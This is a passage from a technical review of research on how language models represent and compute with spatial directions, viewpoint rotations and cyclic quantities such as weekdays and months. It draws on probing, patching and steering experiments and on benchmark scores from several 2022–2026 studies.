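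The location IDs also affect the answers. When Song and colleagues swapped the IDs of the two objects inside the three language models, without changing the text, the answer flipped in up to 47%, 65% and 46% of cases. Random changes of the same size had much weaker effects. A separate direction distinguishes the target from the reference. Strengthening it made all three models more consistent when the roles were exchanged, and one improved from 50% to 59%.

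This is better evidence for displacements than the sums of relation vectors, because it links positions to particular objects. But it covers only scenes with two or three objects in fixed positions, so the IDs could be labels for a few slots instead of points on a continuous scale. To tell left from right, a model must also treat the two sides differently. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) traced this difference in a small image–text model to attention that grows steadily from one side of the image to the other. Removing the source of that gradient reduced left–right accuracy to nearly 50%.

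### Rotations and lookups

All these tests keep the viewpoint fixed. When the viewer turns, a model could multiply its vectors by a rotation matrix, or it could look up each direction's new name in a short table. For a quarter turn to the right, the table would change north to east, east to south, south to west and west to north.

If an experiment uses only quarter turns, it is hard to tell a rotation from a relabelling of four unrelated headings. Suppose a model represents the headings by the perpendicular vectors n, e, s and w. Turning right replaces n by e, e by s, s by w and w by n. The difference n − s then becomes e − w, and e − w becomes s − n, which is −(n − s). In the plane of these two differences, the relabelling is a rotation by 90 degrees. A plot of the four headings could therefore show a square that turns with the viewer, even though the model has only a table of four labels.

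A half turn is even less informative. Rotating a plane by 180 degrees reverses every arrow in it, so the arrow for left becomes the arrow for right. Exchanging the words "left" and "right" has the same effect on those two arrows.

Headings between the four main ones can distinguish a circular code from a table of labels. In a circular code, northeast lies midway between north and east, while in a table it needs its own label, which may be unrelated to the others. The Manhattan taxi model studied by Beckmann and colleagues has something close to a circular code. They sorted rides into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to its destination and combined the groups' average activations into a plane. On new rides, position in this plane gave the bearing with a median error of 18 degrees, less than the width of one group. When they fixed the activation at a chosen angle in the plane, the taxi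 followed that direction over its next 12 moves, also with a median deviation of 18 degrees.

This compass uses the absolute frame, since north stays north however the taxi turns. It is evidence that a transformer can store a direction on a circle and act on it. But setting the compass to a new angle replaces one direction with another, which does not show that the model carries out a turn.

### Turning round in a room

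Two studies from 2026 examined what happens inside models when they process turns. For *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) wrote 19,591 descriptions of someone who turns on the spot in a room two to five times. In one, the person first sees a plate, then turns 90 degrees to the left and sees a faucet, then turns 180 degrees to the right and sees a wardrobe. After a full circle and another 90 degrees to the left, the person should see the plate again. If the last turn leads to a view the text has not described, the right answer is "unknown".

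Most of the analysis concerns Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision–language model that received only text here. It was right 49% of the time, while people made no mistakes. It answered "unknown" 66% of the time, but if every angle in the descriptions is equally likely, that answer is correct in only about 35% of cases. A larger and newer model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was right 97% of the time when it could reason in writing first.

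Yang, Jian and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activation at the end of each instruction to turn. In most layers, the probes predicted the size and direction of the latest turn with over 99% accuracy, as expected, since the text states both. They were less accurate at predicting the viewer's orientation relative to the start. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on orientation rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight, and it was lower in language models without visual training. Nonlinear probes scored higher but showed the same pattern.

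These probes do not show how the model arranges the orientations, because sorting activations into four classes works equally well whether the orientations lie on a circle or are four unrelated labels. The scores also mix easy and hard cases. After the first turn, the orientation is the turn the text has just stated, and first turns make up 28% of all turns in the dataset. Later, a familiar object reveals where the viewer is facing, so the model does not always have to add up the turns.

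They used path patching to find the parts of the model that determine the answer. They paired each description with a copy in which the last turn was reversed, leaving out pairs where both versions had the same answer. While running the model on the original, they replaced the output of one attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, with that head's output from the reversed copy. They held the other heads fixed and measured how far the model's output shifted towards the copy's answer.

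Only a few attention heads had much effect, nearly all in the last eight layers. One attended to every object that might be the answer, including the word "unknown". Two others concentrated on the object that the model then named. A fourth attended to "unknown", and disabling it reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%. The final step therefore seems to be a lookup, in which the model lists the objects mentioned in the text and selects one.

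The step before that, from the old orientation to the new one, remains unexplained. Path patching held the other heads fixed, so an early head could not affect the answer through a later one. A head that computed the new orientation and passed it to a later head would therefore have appeared to have no effect.

Yang, Jian and colleagues conclude that the late heads fail to connect the orientation with the object seen there. To test a remedy, they retrained only the 32 most influential heads on similar descriptions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 79%, compared with 96% when they retrained the whole model. Full retraining lowered the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark by 13 points, while selective retraining lowered it by less than one. The improvement fits their diagnosis but doesn't establish it, because retraining can also give a head a new function.

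### Headings that a probe cannot find

An and colleagues could not recover the heading with a probe, whose R² was about zero in every model and language. In their version of the task, the model is given a starting heading, such as north, and two to ten instructions to turn left, right or around, then picks its final heading from four options. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 28% of the time in English, barely better than guessing. Their description of this group of tasks also mentions reflections and other people's perspectives, but their published algorithm generates only turns.

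They contrast this with the displacements and coordinates in their other tasks, which a probe could partly read, and infer that models do not represent heading as a variable they can manipulate. The difference may have more to do with arithmetic. Displacements add up, so a tally of relation words already gives a fair estimate, but headings wrap around. After one random turn, the left and right possibilities cancel, and the average heading is a vector one third as long as the original, pointing the opposite way. After two turns, it is one ninth as long. A weighted sum of the starting direction and the turn words therefore has an R² of almost zero. A probe could score higher only if the model had worked out the heading, and the model's answers suggest that it hadn't.

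An and colleagues also report that accuracy on these questions fell by 29% when they removed the internal features most closely linked to the task. This result is hard to interpret because the model was already close to chance. The same model got 62% of the questions right in their third group of tasks, which includes rotations of a point about an axis. But the questions mix rotations with moves, reflections and rescaling, so the score does not show how well the model handles rotations.

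### The view from across the table

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a literal rotation inside a model. Alice and Bob sit facing each other, with a plant on Alice's left or right. The model must say which side the plant is on from Alice's or Bob's point of view. For each point of view, the researchers subtracted the average activation for one side from the average for the other, always naming the sides as Alice sees them. They then compared the two resulting directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

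The directions were similar in the early layers, but Bob's turned away from Alice's in later layers. Yang, Chan and colleagues measure this by the largest drop in cosine from the first half of the layers to the second, on a scale from 0 to 2. The drop averaged 1.40 over 20 versions of the prompt. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the later value must average −0.40 or lower, which corresponds to an angle of at least 114 degrees. They found a similar drop, 1.45, when they told the model to lie about whether statements were true, and suggest that rotation may be a general way of transforming a representation.

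Shuffling the left and right labels almost never produced a drop as large as 1.40, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the measure takes the largest drop between any two layers, so zero is not a realistic baseline. A comparison task expected to involve no rotation still scored 0.88.

Any model that answers correctly should also show a reversal, however it arrives at the answer. By the last layers, an activation mostly reflects the word the model is about to produce. If the plant is on Alice's left, that word is "left" for Alice and "right" for Bob, so the directions must end up roughly opposite.

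The gradual turn on the way there can also happen without a rotation, if the model adds an answer while the description fades. Suppose s is a direction for the plant's side as the text describes it, and a, perpendicular to s, is a direction for the coming answer. Alice's direction is then (1 − t)s + ta and Bob's is (1 − t)s − ta, with t rising from 0 to 1. The cosine between them starts at 1, falls to 0.8 when t is 0.25, reaches 0 when t is 0.5 and ends at −1, which looks like a smooth rotation through 180 degrees.

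In an example from Yang, Chan and colleagues, the model correctly answers "right" for Bob. In its explanation, it first puts the plant on Bob's left, then states the rule that what is on Alice's left is on Bob's right. This explanation describes a swap of labels, though a model's explanation is not a reliable guide to its computation. The researchers also looked for attention heads that cause the change, but only in the lying task. In that task, the same few heads affected both the answer and the rotation. The researchers take this as a sign of a common cause, not as proof that the rotation produces the answer.

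### Testing with smaller turns

None of these results shows that a turn acts on a model's vectors as a rotation. A lookup is the simpler explanation for Alice and Bob, and the late heads in the room experiment behave like a lookup. That experiment leaves open how the model gets from one orientation to the next. The model could, for example, add the degrees as numbers, as some models did when they reasoned in writing, and then look up the result.

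A first improvement would be to add a third person, Carol, at the end of the table on Alice's right. Alice's left is then straight ahead for Carol, and Alice's straight ahead is Carol's right. A rotation would map the model's left–right direction onto its front–back direction, and its front–back direction onto the reverse of left–right. This test would rule out a simple change of sign, but a model could still pass it with a lookup table of four labels.

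Turns of 30 degrees would be harder to imitate with unrelated labels. An experimenter could describe a viewer facing each of twelve headings, record the activations, and fit a single matrix that maps each heading's vector to the next. The fit should leave out some headings, because a matrix can map any twelve perpendicular vectors to one another in a ring, even if they are unrelated labels. If the model rotates its vectors, the matrix should also work for the omitted headings, and applying it three times should produce a quarter turn. With unrelated labels, the matrix would fail on the omitted headings because the other vectors would not predict them.

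The experimenter would then apply the matrix to the activation, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model where several objects are. If the model computes with the rotation, every answer should change as though the viewer had turned by 30 degrees, including those about objects not used to fit the matrix. If the stated heading changes but the reported positions of the objects do not, the model stores headings on a circle but does not use that circle to work out what the viewer sees.

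## Whether answers survive rotated axes and shifted positions

Testing a model's answers for symmetry doesn't require looking at its activations. If A is at (2, 5) and B is at (2, 1), with y increasing to the north, then A is 4 units north of B. Moving both points by (10, 3) takes them to (12, 8) and (12, 4), and A is still 4 units north of B. A quarter-turn clockwise about the origin takes (x, y) to (y, −x), so A moves to (5, −2) and B to (1, −2), and A is now 4 units east of B. Swapping A and B in the question reverses the direction, so B is south of A before the turn and west of A after it. A model whose answers respect these symmetries gets every version right, or gets them wrong in matching ways.

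An experimenter can rotate either the scene or the compass, and the first experiments rotated the compass. The two rotations are geometrically equivalent but very different for a language model. Rotating the scene produces another ordinary description, while a compass on which north points right contradicts nearly all the text about directions in the model's training data.

### Grids with relabelled directions

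Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, represented small worlds as text grids of zeros with a single 1. If the 1 was in the top right corner, the correct answer was "northeast". The prompt gave 20 grids with their answers, followed by a new grid. In the rotated worlds, every compass label was rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so "north" might mean the right-hand side. In the random worlds, the labels were shuffled among the positions. A second set of worlds used words such as "left" and "top", and in place of rotation, opposite words were swapped.

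In a harder version, the examples covered only some of the directions, such as north and east, and the test grid showed one of the others. The table gives the share of correct answers for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). The last column is the score for picking a direction word at random.

| Words and test | Original | Rotated or exchanged | Random | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, all directions in the examples | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
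| Compass, tested on missing directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Left, top and so on, all in the examples | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Left, top and so on, tested on missing words | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The four GPT-2 models they tested, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, hardly beat guessing in any world.

The similar scores in the original and rotated worlds show that GPT-3 did not rely only on where north usually goes. The evidence that it used geometry comes from the random world, where it did much worse. A model that learned each label from the 20 examples as an arbitrary name for a part of the grid would do well in all three worlds, provided that each label kept its place throughout the prompt. GPT-3 must therefore have relied on how the directions relate to each other. The test on missing directions supports the same conclusion, because someone who has seen north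 and east can work out south and west in a rotated world but can only guess among the remaining labels in a random one.

However, the relations needed are fairly simple, since it is enough to know that south is the opposite of north and that the bottom of a grid is the opposite of the top. The scores are also low, even though Patel and Pavlick accepted partial answers, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red" in a parallel test on colours. With exact matching, the scores were lower but the pattern was the same. When they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's three most likely, the compass score was 0.88 in the original world and 0.76 in the rotated ones, so rotation may have hurt performance somewhat.

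### Rooms with changed axes

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) stated the new convention instead of leaving the model to infer it. They described 100 rooms, each with three objects in different compass directions, and asked for the objects' coordinates. Normally north was (0, −1) and east was (1, 0), since y increases downwards in most image software. In the altered versions, they swapped two opposite directions, rotated all four, or assigned them at random. A room counted as correct only if all three objects were in the right places, which guessing would achieve about 17% of the time. Each cell gives the percentage of correct rooms when the model answered at once, then the percentage when it was prompted to think step by step.

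| Model | Usual axes | North–south swapped | East–west swapped | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79 / 98 | 57 / 71 | 29 / 23 | 34 / 24 | 6 / 9 | 22 / 13 | 34 / 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 / 82 | 56 / 66 | 32 / 36 | 27 / 27 | 12 / 29 | 17 / 22 | 15 / 22 |
| Claude | 86 / 85 | 51 / 50 | 72 / 71 | 35 / 30 | 45 / 49 | 15 / 11 | 51 / 39 |
| PaLM-2 | 90 / 84 | 88 / 95 | 86 / 80 | 50 / 38 | 93 / 91 | 39 / 38 | 64 / 54 |

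GPT-4 gave the new coordinates of the four directions correctly in at least 99% of cases in every version when asked for them, so misreading the instructions doesn't explain why it misplaced the objects. Its score of 6% after a half turn is well below chance. This suggests that it often used the usual axes, which put every object exactly opposite its true place. PaLM-2 scored much higher after a half turn, but it gave the new directions correctly in only 39% of cases after the 270° rotation, so its low score there may come from misreading the instructions.

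Because the prompt gives all four directions, a model can look each one up without knowing how they relate. A model that rotated a whole map in one operation should still have found the rotated rooms easier than the random ones, where the directions were shuffled. When they answered immediately, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 all did better in the random version than in the average rotated one. The comparison is rough, because there was only one random version and a shuffle can leave some directions in their usual places, but it gives no sign that these models benefited from the regularity of a rotation.

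Familiarity probably explains some of the other differences. Swapping north and south turns the image-software convention into the axes of a school graph, with y increasing upwards. This swap hurt GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 less than any other change did, but Claude did better with east and west swapped.

### Lakes, islands and roads

Rotating the scene instead of the compass produces questions that still look ordinary. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) asks models to imagine walking south along the east shore of a lake and to give the direction of the lake. The answer is west whichever way the walker is heading, because it depends only on the shore. The paper fills six templates of this kind with all eight compass directions, two directions of travel, ten ways of travelling and six grammatical persons, for a total of 5,760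 questions. Every scene therefore has seven rotated copies, and a model with equivariant answers would score equally on all eight versions.

The best model Cohn and Blackwell tested, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, got 59.5% right, where guessing would get 12.5%. Models did worse on directions such as northeast than on the four main ones, and they often favored one direction over its opposite. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "north" 138 times when the answer was south, but "south" only 10 times when it was north. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the answer was west and never made the opposite mistake. Other models favored the opposite directions, so no single bias in English text explains the pattern, and Cohn and Blackwell have no good explanation for it.

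A year later, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) compared 28 models on the same questions. The best was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers), with 92%. Most of its errors came from one template, which describes someone walking east along the south side of an east-west road and asks in which direction the road is. The expected answer is north, but as Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge, the question could also mean which way the road runs. On this template o1 scored 55%, which implies that it got about 99% of the other questions right. GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and everything else right, which made Cohn and Blackwell wonder whether it had been trained on the benchmark.

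By the spring of 2025, the best model's answers were almost symmetric on these questions, but the amount of reasoning behind them still varied with direction. Cohn and Blackwell counted o1's reasoning tokens and found that it used more for the directions in between than for the main four. Among the main four, north took the fewest tokens and east the most. The first difference may have to do with names, since "southwest" combines two words in English, but that doesn't explain why east took more tokens than north. Weaker models' accuracy still depended heavily on orientation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 83% of questions right for southeast and 61% for north.

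### Axes that turn with the walker

Left and right add a difficulty because they turn with the person. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) isolates this difficulty by posing the same task in two frames of reference. For example, a walker starts at (0, 0) facing up the y axis and follows the instructions "right 2, forward 1". If the directions are fixed to the grid, the walk ends at (2, 1). If they turn with the walker, "right 2" means turning right and walking to (2, 0), so "forward 1" then leads to (3, 0).

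In the reverse task, the model received a list of coordinates and wrote the instructions. For the path from (0, 0) through (2, 0) to (2, 1), the answer is "right 2, forward 1" in the fixed frame and "right 2, left 1" in the walker's. The walker's frame has a built-in symmetry. Rotating the whole path a quarter-turn about the start, while keeping the walker's first heading the same, changes only the first instruction in the walker's frame but every instruction in the fixed frame. A third version gave no coordinates and asked models to translate compass directions into the walker's left and right. The table gives the share of instruction lists that were entirely correct.

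| Model | Fixed frame | Walker's frame | Compass to walker's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after extra training | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The prompts for all the models without extra training included a worked example with full reasoning, so the models' own written steps show where they went wrong. Larger models often calculated the new heading correctly after a turn but then did not use it. In one long sequence, GPT-4o turned right while facing −x and gave its new heading as +x instead of +y. "Right" means +x only on the fixed grid, and GPT-4o had switched back to that grid partway through a calculation about turning. In a related task, which asks which side of a viewer an object is on, scores were highest when the viewer faced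 +y, where the viewer's right matches the grid's right.

Gemini made no such mistakes. It also handled longer walks, fractional steps and turns that don't line up with the axes, so a short table of four headings can't explain its answers. It scored only 0.62 out of 1 on a harder task, which required it to follow a walker's instructions, pick out two block structures from a single list of blocks, and state where one was relative to the other. It lost points because it confused similar shapes and sometimes mixed up front and back, so only part of the shortfall has to do with frames of reference.

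The last row of the table gives a reason not to read too much into a high score. A little extra training on worked examples raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the translation task from 0.09 to 0.99. FlanT5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, reached 0.95 in the walker's frame after training on the task.

### Descriptions of real and simulated rooms

*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) tested models on rooms described by people, which are messier than grids. Annotators described photographs of bedrooms, kitchens and other rooms in one of three ways: from an observer's or an object's point of view, by compass directions and walls, or with a mixture of both. The models were then asked 485 questions about the rooms. Most of the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all wrote out their reasoning.

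DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, got 89% right with room-fixed descriptions, 76% with mixed ones and 59% with observer-based ones. The observer-based figure comes from only 46 questions, which also differ in kind from the others. On questions about where one object is relative to another, the model got 12 of 28 right with observer-based descriptions and 50 of 56 with room-fixed ones, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

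Jiang and colleagues conclude that changes of perspective are the main bottleneck, but their scores only partly support this. Four of the eight models in their detailed results did better on questions that required a change of perspective than on questions about fixed positions. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 86% on the perspective questions and 75% on the fixed-position questions. However, none of the perspective questions came with an observer-based description. The models seem to have struggled when the description never fixed the room's own axes, because they had to work out the layout first.

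One of their examples shows how models can rely on a familiar association instead of working out a rotation. A person lies on their back with their head to the north. Their left hand points east, but models tended to pair "left" with "west", as on a map with north at the top.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes viewpoint questions as one level of MentalMap, a benchmark that uses simulated houses and eight languages. Twelve of the 13 models answered enough simple factual questions about the houses correctly for a useful comparison, and in every language they scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions as on the factual ones. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on the factual questions and 23% on the viewpoint questions. Scores also differed widely between viewpoint tasks. When answering at once in English, GPT-4o got 77% on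 a yes-or-no check of a rotation but only 2% when it had to work out the result of a rotation itself.

People did even worse. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, without pencil or paper, and nobody answered any viewpoint question correctly. They infer that working memory limits both people and models. Skipped questions counted as wrong, and people skipped only viewpoint questions and long chains of events, so some of the zeros may mean that they gave up. Either way, people who can obviously find their way around a house scored 0%, so a low score on this level is poor evidence that a model has no usable picture of the room.

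### Scores of the stronger models

Stronger models did much better on a comparable task. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built sets of three connected rooms with 12 objects, each facing a compass direction. In one condition, the models read a log of a program's observations as it explored the rooms, written in phrases such as "front-left and near". They then answered questions such as what would be visible from a given object's position, or in what order objects would pass in front of someone turning on the spot.

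| Model | Direction and distance between objects | View from an object | Order during a full turn | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 98.3 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.7 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 86.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.0 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235B | 40.8 | 69.3 | 40.3 | 45.6 |

In the first two columns, half the credit is for direction and half for distance, so these scores don't isolate errors of direction. GPT-5.2 clearly had no difficulty with turning on the spot. Its score for the view from an object dropped from 88% to 35% when rendered images replaced text, largely because the models could rarely tell from a picture which way an object was facing. When the models had to explore the rooms themselves in text, GPT-5.2 averaged 72% and Gemini 3 Pro 81.5%. Three people averaged 87% under the same conditions, and 99% when they could use instruments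 such as a compass and protractor.

Together with Gemini's perfect scores on the grid, these results mean that the best models of early 2026 could already handle rotated scenes and moving viewpoints in text, as long as the scene was clearly described and not too complicated. The large failures in the 2026 tests came mostly from small or older models, or from models that had to answer without reasoning first. All of these models now have successors, so the scores are more likely to understate than overstate what the newest models can do.

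### Arithmetic on angles

A model that reasons in writing can give symmetric answers even if nothing inside it is symmetric. Measure headings clockwise from north, so that east is 90° and west is 270°. If a viewer faces h and an object lies at bearing b, the object is b − h degrees to the viewer's right. A viewer facing southwest (225°) with a tree to the northwest (315°) has the tree at 90°, directly to the right. Turning the whole scene by θ changes both numbers, but the difference stays the same:

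(b + θ) − (h + θ) = b − h.

Subtracting coordinates cancels shifts in the same way, so the symmetry comes from the subtraction. A model that has learned to subtract numbers and look up "90° means right" will pass any of the tests above, whether it stores 225° as a point on a circle or as an arbitrary label.

The effect of prompting a model to reason step by step depends on the model. On Pan and colleagues' viewpoint questions, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10% to 43% and Qwen3.5-Flash's by 24 points, but lowered GPT-4o's by 4 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 15 and Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. On Wu and colleagues' questions about rooms, GPT-4 was nearly perfect with the prompt when the axes were the usual ones. With altered axes, the prompt raised its score by 14 points when north and south were swapped and by 3 points after a 180° rotation, but lowered it in the other four versions.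 Models trained to reason before answering, such as o1, generally gain more, but Pan and colleagues did not test any.

An answer given immediately is better evidence about the model's internal representation, because the model can't write out the subtraction first. Even then, a model could pass most of these tests with a lookup table of eight headings, since nearly all of them use multiples of 45 or 90 degrees. Smaller turns, like the 30-degree ones suggested above for testing activations, would also test answers more strictly.

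Average accuracy also doesn't show how often a model gets the same scene right before and after a rotation. A model that gets 80% of scenes right in their original orientation and 80% right after a quarter-turn could be right both times in anywhere from 60% to 80% of scenes. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether a model answered a question correctly both before and after they swapped the roles of two objects. The same check would work for rotated scenes, but it should also record errors that rotate with the scene. If a model puts a lake in the north instead of the west, and then in the east instead of the north after the scene makes a quarter-turn clockwise, its answers are wrong but perfectly equivariant.

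Researchers have studied shifts less than rotations. Sidhu and Hockenmaier put viewers and objects at random coordinates, so a model that relied on absolute position would have scored lower. But an average over random positions doesn't show whether moving a particular scene changes the answer. A direct test would add the same amount to every coordinate and compare the answers before and after. The amount should be small enough to keep the same number of digits, because a model that can place an object at (3, 7) but not at (1003, 1007) may only have trouble with long numbers.

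## Whether models compute with the geometry

A map in a model's activations affects its answers only if later layers use it, and a probe cannot show that they do. Suppose one component of an activation identifies a city's country, another happens to vary with the city's latitude, and the later layers multiply the second by zero. A probe would predict latitude with an R² of 1, but the model would give the same answers without the second component.

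To find out what the later layers use, researchers change an activation while the model is running and see how the output changes. They can set part of the activation to zero or to an average (ablation), copy in the same part from a run on another prompt (patching), or move it to a value of their choice (steering). The answers have to change in the way the geometry predicts, because a large push in almost any direction will disturb a model's output. Tehenan and colleagues' steering of spatial relations did not meet this standard.

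### A neuron for the decade

Each unit of a feed-forward part, called a neuron, computes a number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. One of these, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

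They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They then fixed the neuron at each of a range of values on every token of the prompt. This was enough to change the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a famous song, a film and a book.

They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while running the model on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten predictions whose loss rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a rise of 2.11 means that this probability fell by a factor of about 8.

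| Neuron | The ten predictions that suffered most | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Space, layer 20, no. 7573 | climate types, temperatures and the hottest month | 2.11 |
| Space, layer 20, no. 7423 | mostly "Europe" or a part of Europe | 1.97 |
| Time, layer 18, no. 9387 | mostly song and album titles, many from the early 1990s | 2.25 |
| Time, layer 19, no. 3610 (the one they also fixed) | mostly song and album titles, and two digits of years | 1.08 |

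Changing the neuron's value moved Llama-2's answer from one decade to another, which is good evidence that the model uses something like a timeline. But the neuron might act directly on the digits, for example by raising the probability of "9" and lowering that of "5". A stricter test would be to ask the model whether the song came out before or after some event. If changing the same neuron changed that answer too, the model would be using a date.

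The evidence about maps is weaker because Gurnee and Tegmark did not steer a space neuron. Climate depends on latitude, so a neuron that responds to tropical weather would correlate with latitude even in a model with no map. The other space neuron could respond only to whether a place is in Europe.

### Counting months

The best-known evidence that models compute with geometry concerns days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". On the token for the starting day, the activations for the seven days formed a circle. The researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so that the model could get the day only from the circle. In early layers, this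 changed the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. They concluded that the models use these circles to solve the problems.

The intervention only changes which day the model starts from, so it does not show that the model starts at Monday and turns by two sevenths of a circle. It would work just as well if later layers looked up which of the seven points they had received and then counted in some other way.

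*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B to the last token of the prompt and found that the model counts in another way. For "what month is six months after August?", the feed-forward part of layer 18 computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert to February. A circle for the answer does not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

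Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between month questions and plain addition. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a month question should make the model answer "February". These patches worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch. Copying from a month question into an addition problem made the model give the sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the model never answered with a month.

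The most telling result is that, after patching, the model gave different numbers for 3 and 15, even though both correspond to the same answer, March. They would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the model cannot be doing the addition on that circle.

The model does use other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a step of 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees. Adding 8 turns it by 288 degrees to 144, the position of 4, which is the last digit of 14. About 0.2% of the neurons in the layer, 28 in total, perform most of this computation. When Feucht and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. They also found these circles using only addition problems, then steered them during month questions, which changed the month as expected. They had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so other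 parts of the activation probably also carry the sum.

The two studies are compatible because they changed different tokens. The model identifies the month from the circle on the word "August", converts the month to a number, adds, and converts the sum back to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the last conversion happens, and they studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

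Although the months lie on a circle, Llama's answers are not symmetric. When Llama had to count forward by twelve months or fewer, it answered 82% of the questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the count passed December. Rotating the circle would be no harder there than in June. Llama seems to have trouble converting the sum to a month. In 63% of the patches from month questions it had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, it had the correct sum.

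### Curved and straight paths

In these experiments, the activation jumps from one day to another. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the activation in small steps instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and people's ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the last token's activations at layer 28, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They compared 50 steps along this curve with 50 steps along the straight line between the same endpoints.

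On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days, and words unrelated to the question sometimes became more likely than any day. The straight path crosses the inside of the circle, where the model's activations do not normally lie.

Their isometry score measures whether distances inside the model match distances between its outputs. For each answer, they took the model's average probabilities over all the possible answers, and drew a second curve through these. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

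d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

and adding up small steps gives the length along the curve. The score is the correlation, over pairs of points, between the internal length and the output length. The table also gives the correlation when straight lines replace the internal curve. The last two columns measure how far the outputs strayed from their normal curve during steering, so lower is better.

| Represented quantity | Isometry, curve | Isometry, straight line | Straying, curve | Straying, straight line |
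|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 0.99 | 0.90 | | |
| 9 × 9 cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 | | |

The grid and the cylinder are the only spatial cases. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to positions and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, so it could learn which words were neighbours. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Steering along one coordinate of the grid's surface changed the predicted row and left the column nearly the same. One would want to see the same result for a map of real places, but the study does not cover real places.

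A high isometry score still allows uneven spacing. If five points are one unit apart on the internal curve and the gaps between them on the output curve are 1, 2, 1 and 2, the correlation over all pairs is still 0.97. The fitted curve also passes exactly through the average activation for each answer. Steering to one of those points is the same as copying in that average, which should work however the model encodes the answers, so only the points in between test whether the model uses the curve.

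Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined those points for weekdays in the same model. They steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28, where a change has few layers left to pass through before the output. They changed the representation of the day's name in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Early steering gave the same pattern with Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions. They conclude that the model treats the days as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

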